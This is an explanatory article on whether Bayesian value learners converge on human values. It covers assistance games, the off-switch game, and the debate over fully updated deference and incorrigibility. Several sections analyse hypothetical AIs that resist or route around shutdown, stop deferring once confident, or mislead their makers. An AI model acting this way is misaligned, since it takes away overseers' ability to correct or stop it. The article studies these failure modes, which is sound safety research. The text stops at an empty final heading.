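# Would a Bayesian value learner converge on human values, and does superhuman capability require good Bayesian reasoning?

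## Value learning and Bayesian updating

A value learner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that begins uncertain about what certain people, its principals, want, treats their behaviour and feedback as evidence about it, and acts on its current best estimate. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, and is a response to the fact that nobody has managed to write down human values in a form that a machine could safely maximise. Soares argued in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, and that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. The designers of a value learner specify a starting set of guesses about the values and a rule for revising them, with Bayes's rule as the standard choice, rather than the values themselves.

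### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift belief from one hypothesis to another. It takes its name from Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on probability appeared in 1764, after his death. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a general form that amounts to this:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

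The upright bar means "given". P(H₁) and P(H₂) are the priors, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the evidence, and the terms on the left are the posteriors, their probabilities after it. P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if H₁ is true. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, no amount of that evidence changes the odds between them. A hypothesis with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero, because updating multiplies the prior. The hypotheses with nonzero priors make up the reasoner's hypothesis space.

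### An AI that learns what to value

The first formal statement of the idea came from Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was arguing against reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward. Collecting reward is not a human goal, so a very capable system of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to its makers. Dewey replaced the reward with a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that score possible histories of the world) and gave each a probability that depends on everything the agent has observed and done. A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, sets out in plain words how such an agent chooses. It looks through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

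expected utility = Σ over futures of P(future | action) × Σ over utility functions of P(U | future) × U(future)

The inner weights are the probabilities the agent would hold after that future had happened. The agent therefore takes future evidence into account when it chooses, so asking a question can be better than acting immediately on a hunch.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates value learning with a thought experiment. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope and gives an AI the final goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The AI does not know at first what is written on the paper, but it can form hypotheses and assign them probabilities. A reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 21* (2015), contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Suppose an owner says "friendly" whenever the AI does something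 good. A reinforcement learner might come to pursue the word itself, by any means that produced it. A value learner treats the word as evidence that its action was good, and tricking the owner into saying it more often would only make that evidence less reliable. This holds as long as the AI believes that the owner says the word because the action is good. If it believes instead that the word is what makes the action good, it behaves like the reinforcement learner.

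### From behaviour to values

A Bayesian value learner has to infer a person's values from their behaviour and feedback. If someone picks tea over coffee, the learner needs to know how probable that choice would be if the person valued tea more, and how probable it would be if they valued coffee more. These likelihoods come from the learner's model of people, which is an assumption about how values produce behaviour and feedback.

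The crudest model has people always choosing what is best for them. It breaks at the first slip, because a single absent-minded cup of coffee would send the probability of "prefers tea" to zero for good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that most current algorithms assume either this perfect optimality or one of two noisy versions of it. The better known of the noisy versions is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

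P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ open to the person. Here r is the reward function, a numerical score that represents what the person values, and β measures how reliably the person picks what scores higher. At β = 0 the choice is random; as β grows it approaches perfection. The formula has some theory behind it. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal distribution for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount another derivation, in which a Boltzmann policy is the best one for an agent that starts out indifferent and has only so much energy to spend on finding out which actions pay.

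A learner has two hypotheses about its principal, Ana, either that she values tea over coffee by one unit or that she values coffee over tea by one unit. With β = 1, each hypothesis gives her preferred drink a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%, and the other drink 27%. A choice of tea is therefore e (about 2.7) times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Starting from even odds, one tea moves the learner to 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, two teas to 7.4 to 1, and three to about 20 to 1, a posterior of 95%. Each coffee divides the odds by 2.7, so only the difference between the numbers of teas and coffees matters. After twenty drinks, fifteen of them tea, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A learner that started at 20 to 1 in favour of coffee would be at about even odds if the first three drinks were tea, and at more than 1,000 to 1 for tea after all twenty,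 so the prior matters a good deal at first but very little after many observations.

What the learner infers from Ana's choices depends on β. With β at 0.1, three cups of tea give odds of only 1.35 to 1 that she prefers tea, while with β at 3, one cup gives odds of 20 to 1. If the learner's model set β at −1, meaning that people tend to pick the worse option, the same three cups would give odds of 20 to 1 that she prefers coffee, and each further cup of tea would make the learner more confident in that mistake.

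Inverse reinforcement learning extends this inference to sequences of actions. It looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for inferring rewards from optimal behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian version, with a prior over reward functions and a Boltzmann likelihood. Because an action can lead to reward much later, the exponent in the likelihood contains the action's Q-value, the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting optimally. The method keeps a distribution over reward functions because behaviour seldom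 identifies a single one. In the paper's example, an expert keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads back to the same state or to either of two others, and the reward could be in any of the three.

Jeon and colleagues showed that many other kinds of feedback fit the same formula, provided the learner knows which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Someone who compares two recordings of a robot has two options. Someone who demonstrates a task has implicitly chosen among all the demonstrations they could have given. Someone who presses the off switch has chosen the robot's behaviour so far, followed by standing still, over whatever it was about to do next. The weakness of this approach is that the learner has to guess the options when they are implicit, and may guess wrongly.

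### Three things "converge" can mean

A value learner's convergence may mean any of three things: its posterior settles on one hypothesis, its predictions become accurate, or its actions become as good as if it had known the values all along. These do not always occur together, even when the values are only preferences about hot drinks.

Suppose Ana prefers tea by two units, so she picks it 88% of the time, but the learner still has only its two one-unit hypotheses. Its posterior will converge on the hypothesis that she prefers tea. However much data it sees, it will keep predicting that she picks tea 73% of the time, because neither hypothesis matches the strength of her preference. It will still serve her tea, as a learner that knew her values would.

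The learner might instead have a different pair of hypotheses: Ana likes the taste of tea, or she wants less caffeine. Under each hypothesis, what she cares about is worth one unit to her. When tea and coffee are the only drinks, both hypotheses predict that she will choose tea 73% of the time, so her choices never move the posterior from the prior. If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's forecasts are right from the start, and it serves her without mistakes. It could make mistakes once decaffeinated coffee is available, because the hypotheses disagree about whether she would like it as much as tea.

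Ramachandran and Amir similarly distinguished reward learning, which aims to estimate the reward function accurately, from apprenticeship learning, which aims to act well. They proved that an apprenticeship learner choosing a policy on the evidence it already has should follow the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions in its posterior. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the reward functions and then computing the policy's value gives the same result as averaging its values under each reward function. At 20 to 1 for tea, the average reward favours tea by about 0.9 of a unit, so the learner can pour tea while still uncertain which reward function is correct.

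Principals have most reason to care about the AI's actions, and how much the AI must learn about human values to act well depends on what they ask it to do. Serving drinks requires little. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the other extreme, which is learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI optimising it could make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah treats this as enough for safety only under the assumption that as much data and computation as desired is available. The data would include observations of what a person does in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of their life so far.

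### Approximating the rule

No real machine can apply Bayes's rule exactly to anything as large as human values. Thirty yes-or-no questions about what someone values allow more than a billion combinations of answers, and the rule requires a likelihood for every one. In inverse reinforcement learning, even one likelihood takes a lot of computation, because the learner must first work out how a person with a given reward function would plan. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original method may have to solve this planning problem thousands of times, and that the posterior generally has no exact formula. The theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, spreads its prior over every computable hypothesis and would need infinite computation.

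Practitioners instead approximate the posterior. One family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk through the hypothesis space. At each step the program proposes a new reward function and moves to it with a probability that depends on the ratio of its posterior probability to that of the current one. The overall probability of the evidence, which is the hardest term to compute, cancels out of this ratio. After enough steps, the share of time the walk has spent in each region approximates the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir ran such a walk on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, and on a 16-state problem the samples lay very close to the true distribution. Bajgar and colleagues reduced the computation by walking through Q-values and deriving the rewards from them, which is far easier than the reverse.

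Variational methods instead fix a simple family of distributions in advance and search for the member nearest the posterior. They usually take less computation, but the approximation will be poor if nothing in the family resembles the posterior. Keeping only the best-fitting reward function takes the least computation, but it discards the uncertainty, which defeats much of the purpose of a value learner.

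The wider sense of "approximate Bayesian reasoning", which is the one that matters for arguments about very capable AI, covers any reasoning with limited computation whose results come close to those of Bayes's rule. The machine need not ever multiply a prior by a likelihood. How close the results must be is an open question, so the term is easy to apply too broadly.

### The two questions and the argument that joins them

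Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, thinks a value learner that updates by Bayes's rule, or something near it, would arrive at the values of its principals. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), he says that value learning converges to human values by construction, as long as the AI starts near enough to them, within a "basin of attraction".

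Dearnaley also argues that an AI that can outdo people at science and engineering must be good at Bayesian reasoning. The 2024 essay treats "the scientific method" as another name for approximate Bayesian reasoning, and Dearnaley makes the fuller case in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023). STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI at or above skilled human level on most tasks. Dearnaley argues that to do research, such a system must hold several conflicting models of the world at once, unsure which is correct, and perform "something approximating Bayesian updates on them". Its priors can only be fallible guesses, but after a few good updates the result depends only weakly on them.

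Together, the two answers make an argument for optimism. An AI that cannot do science is unlikely to improve itself explosively, so the AI to worry about is one that can do science. (Dearnaley sets aside systems that are superhuman only at manipulating people.) To do science reliably, an AI must notice when it is using a model outside the range where the model works, and it must allow for the fact that the option with the highest estimated value is often the one it has most overestimated. A value learner needs the same skills to avoid mistakes about human values. On this view, the faults that would cause those mistakes would already have ruined the AI's research, so an AI capable enough to be dangerous could also learn what its principals want.

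The argument applies only to AIs that are value learners. Dearnaley predicted "Doom" for a research-capable AI with a hand-written utility function. Even if superhuman capability requires good Bayesian reasoning, a Bayesian value learner may still not converge on human values. The learner whose model assumed that Ana picks the worse drink applied Bayes's rule correctly and became confident that she wanted coffee. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), Dearnaley estimates that the work of alignment is perhaps 10 to 20% done and is "not comfortable" with having AGI align itself unsupervised.

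## The case that a value learner will converge

Dearnaley makes the case for convergence across several essays, and other researchers have worked out parts of it mathematically. Assembled from these sources, it runs:

1. The AI's goal is to do what its principals want, and it treats its current account of what they want as an estimate that could be wrong.
2. A better estimate would help it achieve that goal, so it has a reason to gather evidence about its principals and to let them correct it.
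3. Its prior gives reasonable weight to something close to the truth. An AI trained on a vast amount of human writing could start with such a prior.
4. It is good enough at research that each round of revision brings its estimate closer to the truth, on balance.
5. Its estimate therefore converges on its principals' values, and its actions come to serve them.

If this is right, designers only need their first attempt to be close enough that the AI can correct its remaining errors by learning, with their help.

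### Why learning pays

A value learner that misjudges what its principals want fails by its own standard, so it has a reason to learn what they want, whatever that turns out to be. In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, Dearnaley concludes that a capable value learner would take up alignment research of its own accord. The need for this research grows with the learner's power, because its model of human preferences will be most reliable for situations that people have lived through and judged, and a powerful AI could soon bring about situations that nobody has experienced. A cautious learner would avoid those situations until it knew more, so Dearnaley suggests that progress after AGI might have to wait for surveys of what people want from the new possibilities. On this view, even an AI that was good at physics and poor at psychology would see the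 weakness as urgent and work on it.

Russell builds a proposal for safe AI on the same idea. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, he asks designers to give a machine one objective, the satisfaction of human preferences, to leave it uncertain what those preferences are, and to make human behaviour its main source of information about them. The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine does well by working out the person's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their opinion of its work. Russell sees these games as a possible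 foundation for keeping superintelligent machines under human control.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would let a person switch it off. Their robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

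Suppose Ana's household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the papers are junk, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and 0.4 that they are letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −20. Throwing them out at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for Ana to decide, and she judges correctly, she will let it throw out the papers if they are junk and switch it off if they are letters. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

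Waiting for a rational person is never the worse choice, whatever the numbers. Write U for what the action is worth to the person, and E for the average over the robot's beliefs about U:

value of acting = E[U]

value of switching off = 0

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

The last line holds because a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 6) and the expected loss from the bad ones (here 8).

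This is an instance of a general result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. It applies here only if the robot treats Ana's use of the switch as information about what the papers are worth. If the robot thought she was equally likely to press the switch whatever they were worth, the expected value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the higher of the two.

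People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes serious errors less often than minor ones. With β at 0.1, Ana would allow the clearance 73% of the time if it were worth +10 to her and 12% of the time if it were worth −20. The table compares the robot's options under its original belief with its options if it were 99% sure the papers are junk.

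| Probability that the papers are junk | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, if Ana never errs | Wait, if β = 0.1 | Wait, if Ana chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 | −1 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The unsure robot still does best by waiting for Ana, even though she can make mistakes. The confident robot would wait if Ana never made mistakes, but because she can, it does better by throwing the papers out without asking. People would sometimes want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

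For a belief shaped like a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

advantage = σ² × (the person's average responsiveness) − |μ| × (the probability of a correction)

Responsiveness here means how fast the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable. A correction is a decision the person makes against the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if those decisions were random. So the robot defers when it is unsure and the person's judgement is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

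Designers could try to make the robot always wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues this made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. This result supports the optimists' case because it means that accurate reasoning and willingness to accept correction go together, at least while the robot has much to learn. The criticism known as fully updated deference starts from the fact that the advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

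The theorem also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Russell's proposal has to cover machines with many sources, so the theorem supports the proposal but doesn't prove it.

### An assistance game with real players

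The off-switch game has one decision and one unknown number. In larger games, the machine has to plan many steps ahead without knowing the goal, and it needs an accurate model of how the person will behave. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint of the house, and the player and the assistant both gain a point for every correct change to the blocks and lose one for every wrong change.

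A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, the new method, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and predicts the player's next move and the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house. A search program then uses these predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions. In training, the loss is higher when the network gives the correct block a lower probability. The average loss is lowest when the network outputs the Bayesian posterior, so the system learns to approximate the result of Bayes's rule without applying the rule itself.

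With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers train chatbots to imitate good answers, built about 3% and saved the player only a few actions. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by its response to corrections, as it would often remove similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

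The choice of simulated player made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of people, using recordings of five subjects. The two models that assumed near-optimal play, one of them an approximation to Boltzmann rationality, finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while the real subjects finished 42%. These two were also by far the worst at predicting people's moves. The most useful model imitated recorded human play and added some planning. For a value learner, this is a warning as well as a success, because the usual assumption about how goals produce behaviour failed even for stacking blocks.

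The experiment supports convergence by showing that a machine can keep track of an enormous range of possible goals and act well on what it infers. It does not test whether the prior covers the truth, because the test houses, though new to the assistant, came from the same collection as the training houses, and each player had a fixed blueprint as a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant has completed it. Because the assistant would be rewarded for the result of the whole conversation, it would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear.

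### Basins of attraction

A value learner converges only if its revisions keep moving it toward human values over many rounds. Optimists compare this to a basin of attraction, such as a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word broadly, for an AI that helps people find its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. He argued that most agents would build successors that share their goals, including any errors, while a corrigible AI would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knew those preferences only roughly, it would know that the overseer wanted the approximation to improve. Christiano pictured a series of such systems walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, whereas systems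 that had to preserve exactly the right values would be crossing a balance beam. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critic interprets this as an abstract description of engineers testing and fixing one design after another.

Christiano's claim about a basin of attraction concerns a different kind of AI from Dearnaley's. As *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* notes, Christiano was contrasting corrigible AI with ambitious value learning. His corrigible AI serves its overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to switch it off. It turns off because the overseer wants it to, without relying on a delicate balance of incentives. It does not need a detailed theory of human values to predict that people object to lies, or to a machine that ignores its off button. Christiano doubted that an AI which accepted correction only as a means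 to its overseer's long-term values would tolerate errors as well. If an assistance-game learner inferred values slightly different from those the overseer would reach on reflection, the two could become adversaries. He thought such a difference quite likely because the learner's model was bound to be misspecified.

A comment under Christiano's essay describes how a Bayesian value learner might still become corrigible. If somebody deliberately presses its off switch, that is strong evidence that its plans are bad for people, perhaps catastrophically so. It should then shut down, or at least become more cautious and ask what is wrong. Tricking people into leaving the switch alone would ruin a valuable source of evidence. The commenter proposes that the AI regularly survey people on whether it should shut down.

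Dearnaley thinks the basin extends well beyond systems designed as value learners. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), he argues that an AI only has to be close enough to alignment to grasp a few simple facts: that fallible people made it, that they would want its goals to match theirs, that any mismatch is a design fault, and that their wishes should come before its own. From these it could work out for itself that it ought to start learning their values. He calls the basin "moderately large", though he thinks an AI with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly start outside it.

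Dearnaley's follow-up essay, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, sets out three requirements for convergence.

The AI must be willing to change its goals. This is hard because an AI that uses its present goals to judge a proposed replacement will always reject it, and if it used the new goals to judge, it would always approve them. Neither judgment shows which goals are better. Dearnaley's solution, which a value learner already follows, is for the AI to treat the choice as a question of fact and weigh the evidence on whether the old goals or the new ones are closer to what its makers would have chosen with more knowledge and ability.

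The changes must also be directed at human values. The AI has to understand that people would want it aligned, which Dearnaley considers fairly obvious, and it has to care. A reader objected that an AI need not adopt the purpose people had in making it. It could understand that they had given it the wrong goal and still pursue it. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system that reliably acts as if its purpose is to do what people want. The objection is strongest against an AI that is supposed to reason its way into value learning. A value learner cares from the start, but designers first have to succeed in building one.

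Finally, the process must make net progress at each round and never leave the basin. Dearnaley describes this as a large and difficult research project that draws on psychology, economics and the other social sciences as well as AI engineering, and involves people as participants and colleagues. The AI must be able to make a real contribution to scientific research, which he thinks requires something close to Bayesian reasoning. Net progress in the early rounds does not guarantee that the process will reach the exact truth. Suppose each round halves the error in the AI's goals but adds one unit of new error. An error of 16 then falls to 9, 5.5 and 3.75, but never below 2. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error of 2 can do.

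Value learning may have no single correct end point. Dearnaley considers a case with two slightly different ways of being fully aligned. While the AI is far from both, the same changes bring it closer to each, so it can make progress without choosing between them. It has to choose only when it gets near, and the choice may be hard to work out.

### A language model as the prior

Any Bayesian learner needs a prior. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley estimates that a passable description of human values would take up very roughly a gigabyte. That is far too much to write by hand, but small compared with what a large language model absorbs from its training text. He says that language models have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about the time of GPT-4 (2023), and that a model small enough for a phone could do a fair job for a single culture.

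A good prior of this kind could greatly reduce the evidence a learner needs. Faced with thirty yes-or-no questions about someone's values, a learner that began with no idea would assign the right combination of answers a probability of less than one in a billion. If a language model assigned the right answer to each question a probability of 90%, and the questions were independent, the right combination would start at about 4%. If the model were badly wrong about one question and assigned its right answer only 1%, the right combination would start at about 1 in 2,000, and a moderate amount of good evidence could overcome those odds.

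This calculation overstates the language model's reliability by treating its errors as unrelated. If people's writing misrepresents what they want, many of the thirty answers could be wrong in the same direction. Dearnaley expects further evidence to correct such mistakes. He regards training a language model as a good approximation to Bayesian learning, so designers could fine-tune or periodically retrain the model on what the AI had found out. When a reader doubted that learning from feedback would be so predictable, Dearnaley replied that a value learner converges like any other Bayesian learner, provided that its priors are "not completely screwed up". His reply assumes that the learner has a sound model of people, which the learner that inferred Ana wanted coffee did not have.

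### The limits that Dearnaley sets

Even a very good prior does not give an AI the motive to act on it. Dearnaley believes that the danger of extinction comes from AI that understands people's wish to survive and does not care about it. Language models make this worse in one respect, because they learn to imitate people, who look after themselves. He imagines a scale with complete devotion to an AI's makers at one end and the self-interest of an evolved animal at the other. An AI near the devoted end would agree that its remaining selfishness was a fault and let people remove it, while one near the selfish end might understand the argument and refuse. The point of balance between these outcomes is on the rim of the basin, but nobody knows where on the scale it falls.

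A language model also has no single position on this scale, because it can play many characters with different goals, and a prompt can switch it from one to another. Dearnaley thinks it is possible to build a superintelligent system that behaves well 90% of the time and tries to take over the world the other 10%. The argument for convergence would then apply to only some of its conversations.

It may be hard to tell whether a particular AI is inside the basin. Its own account is weak evidence, because although an AI inside the basin would help its makers find out, one outside it would try to mislead them. Dearnaley's 2024 essay recommends experiments, such as testing, while the AI is still contained, whether it will let people reduce its self-interest.

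This is a large part of why Dearnaley does not want AGI to align itself unsupervised. He estimates that alignment is 10 to 20% done. If the field keeps growing at its recent rate of about 20% a year, alignment would be some 25 to 50% done in five years, which is roughly the least time he hopes remains before AGI. He welcomes AI help in closing the gap, but he compares handing over the whole job to asking what may be a fox to design a henhouse. He thinks this work needs closer human supervision than any other research AI does, because the AI would be working on itself.

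## The case that it will settle on the wrong values and stop deferring

The pessimists agree with the optimists that a value learner would try to find out what its principals want and could learn quickly. But they object that it would accept correction only while it had something to gain from it, and that by the time it had nothing more to gain, it might be confident of the wrong values. Its principals would then be unable to correct it when they most needed to.

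### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. In his example, an AI has three hypotheses about what people value, and no single outcome does well under all three. An AI that manages a valley for a town could be in the same position. It thinks the townspeople want farmland, forest or a reservoir, all equally likely. When it begins to clear fields, people run for the off switch. The AI concludes that they don't want farmland, which leaves forest and reservoir at 50% each. The table gives made-up scores out of 100 for the AI's options.

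| Option | Score if people want forest | Score if people want a reservoir | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant forest everywhere | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Flood the whole valley | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Half forest, half reservoir | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the valley to the people | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which they want, then do it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI couldn't study the town first, it would let people switch it off. They would do the work less well than the AI could, but they know which work to do, so they would score 70 to the AI's 50. More uncertainty would strengthen this preference. With a hundred equally likely uses for the valley, giving each an equal share would score only 1, so the AI would defer even to people it considered clumsy. But staying on to study the town would delay the work only a little, and the AI could then do the work itself and score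 95.

An AI can reason this way long before it has finished learning. If it foresees that it will find the answer later, it has a reason to protect itself from the off switch now. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI would behave from the start as if it already had the goal it will reach after taking in all the evidence it can reasonably get. He calls that goal T. People have little need of an off switch if T matches what they want, but if it doesn't, the AI will resist shutdown just as an AI with a fixed, wrong goal would. It will also resist changes to its prior or its learning rule, because they would lead it to a goal other than T.

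Suppose the townspeople want the valley left alone, but none of the AI's hypotheses includes that preference. Further study will then settle only whether the AI plants trees or floods the land. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a starker example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. It asks them, learns that it is red, and starts filling the universe with red paperclips.

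Making the answer impossible to learn by observation would not keep the AI deferring. The AI defers only because it believes that people's actions follow the values it is trying to serve. If they do, it can learn those values by watching, and if they don't, it has no reason to leave the valley to the people. An AI that expects to learn nothing more acts on the average of its hypotheses, however uncertain it remains. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* therefore attributes a Bayesian agent's caution to the information it expects to gain, and adds that this expected gain soon falls to zero.

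Another possible repair is to make the AI doubt its own learning. In the valley, it would prefer shutdown if it thought there was more than about a 26% chance that its final conclusion would be worthless, since 74% of 95 is about 70. The doubt is hard to maintain because when people run for the switch, the AI updates on that and then trusts the updated view. Yudkowsky wants an AI that expects its conclusion to be wrong even after it has allowed for this expectation. He compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which an excellent predictor tells a traveller that Death will find him in whichever of two cities he chooses. Yudkowsky does not claim to know a decision theory that would turn this into a design.

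The off-switch theorem does not rule this out, because the advantage of waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that the switch could remain useful even if a robot knew someone's values perfectly, because the person might know a fact that the robot doesn't. But this helps much less if the robot has settled on the wrong values.

### Carey's sign error

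A learner can also go wrong because of a mistake in its code. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out several examples. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for the assistance game.) In one example, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The machine treats the person's orders as evidence about θ. But in 10% of cases the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the machine scores the risky path as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

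A machine with the wrong sign prefers the risky path whatever θ is, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the average by 2.5. They can't gain more than 2 in any game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. An off switch makes no difference, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty machine is certain that continuing is worth at least 2. Learning makes things worse, because if the machine became sure that θ was 1, it would value a loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

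Carey tried several repairs:

- Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown command lets the person order the safe path and stop the machine if it takes the other one. The average result is then 0.9. But if the machine can go around the place where the switch works, the faulty version does so and the losses return.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing.
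- A reward that exactly compensates the machine for being off leaves the result to trifles. The faulty machine allows shutdown if avoiding the switch has a small cost, and avoids it if the switch's parts would be slightly useful for something else.

The off-switch theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot has the correct posterior. If designers gave sign errors some probability in the prior, the robot could learn that it had one, but it would still be incorrigible about any mistake they had not thought of. People install an off switch in case their other precautions fail, so Carey considers the theorem "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify and that the robot would have no incentive to remove.

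### Smaller departures from the theorem

Ordinary complications can weaken deference too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. It would obey if there were only one round, but with 99 left it does better by staying on and proposing the other action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" restored obedience, but it failed again when people made mistakes or when asking them carried a penalty. These failures were mostly much milder than Carey's, because most of the disobedient robots paused or looked for more information and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just rejected.

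*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a noisy signal can lead an AI to stop deferring. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, which it thinks is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. The expected value is 40 if Rob books at once and 40.5 if it asks her first. Because asking adds only 0.5, Rob should book without asking if it would mishear her yes or no more than about 1.2% of the time.

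Neth's other point is that free information is guaranteed not to lower the expected value of a decision only if the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. No real machine can be certain of that, and any chance that it will fail to do so creates some situation in which it should refuse the information. An approximate Bayesian reasoner, which is all that Dearnaley asks for, therefore loses the guarantee. Neth does not show that such situations would be common, and the machine might still defer most of the time. Perfectly rational people do not restore the guarantee either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues found that an AI with private information may sometimes avoid shutdown even when helping such people.

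### Replies to Yudkowsky

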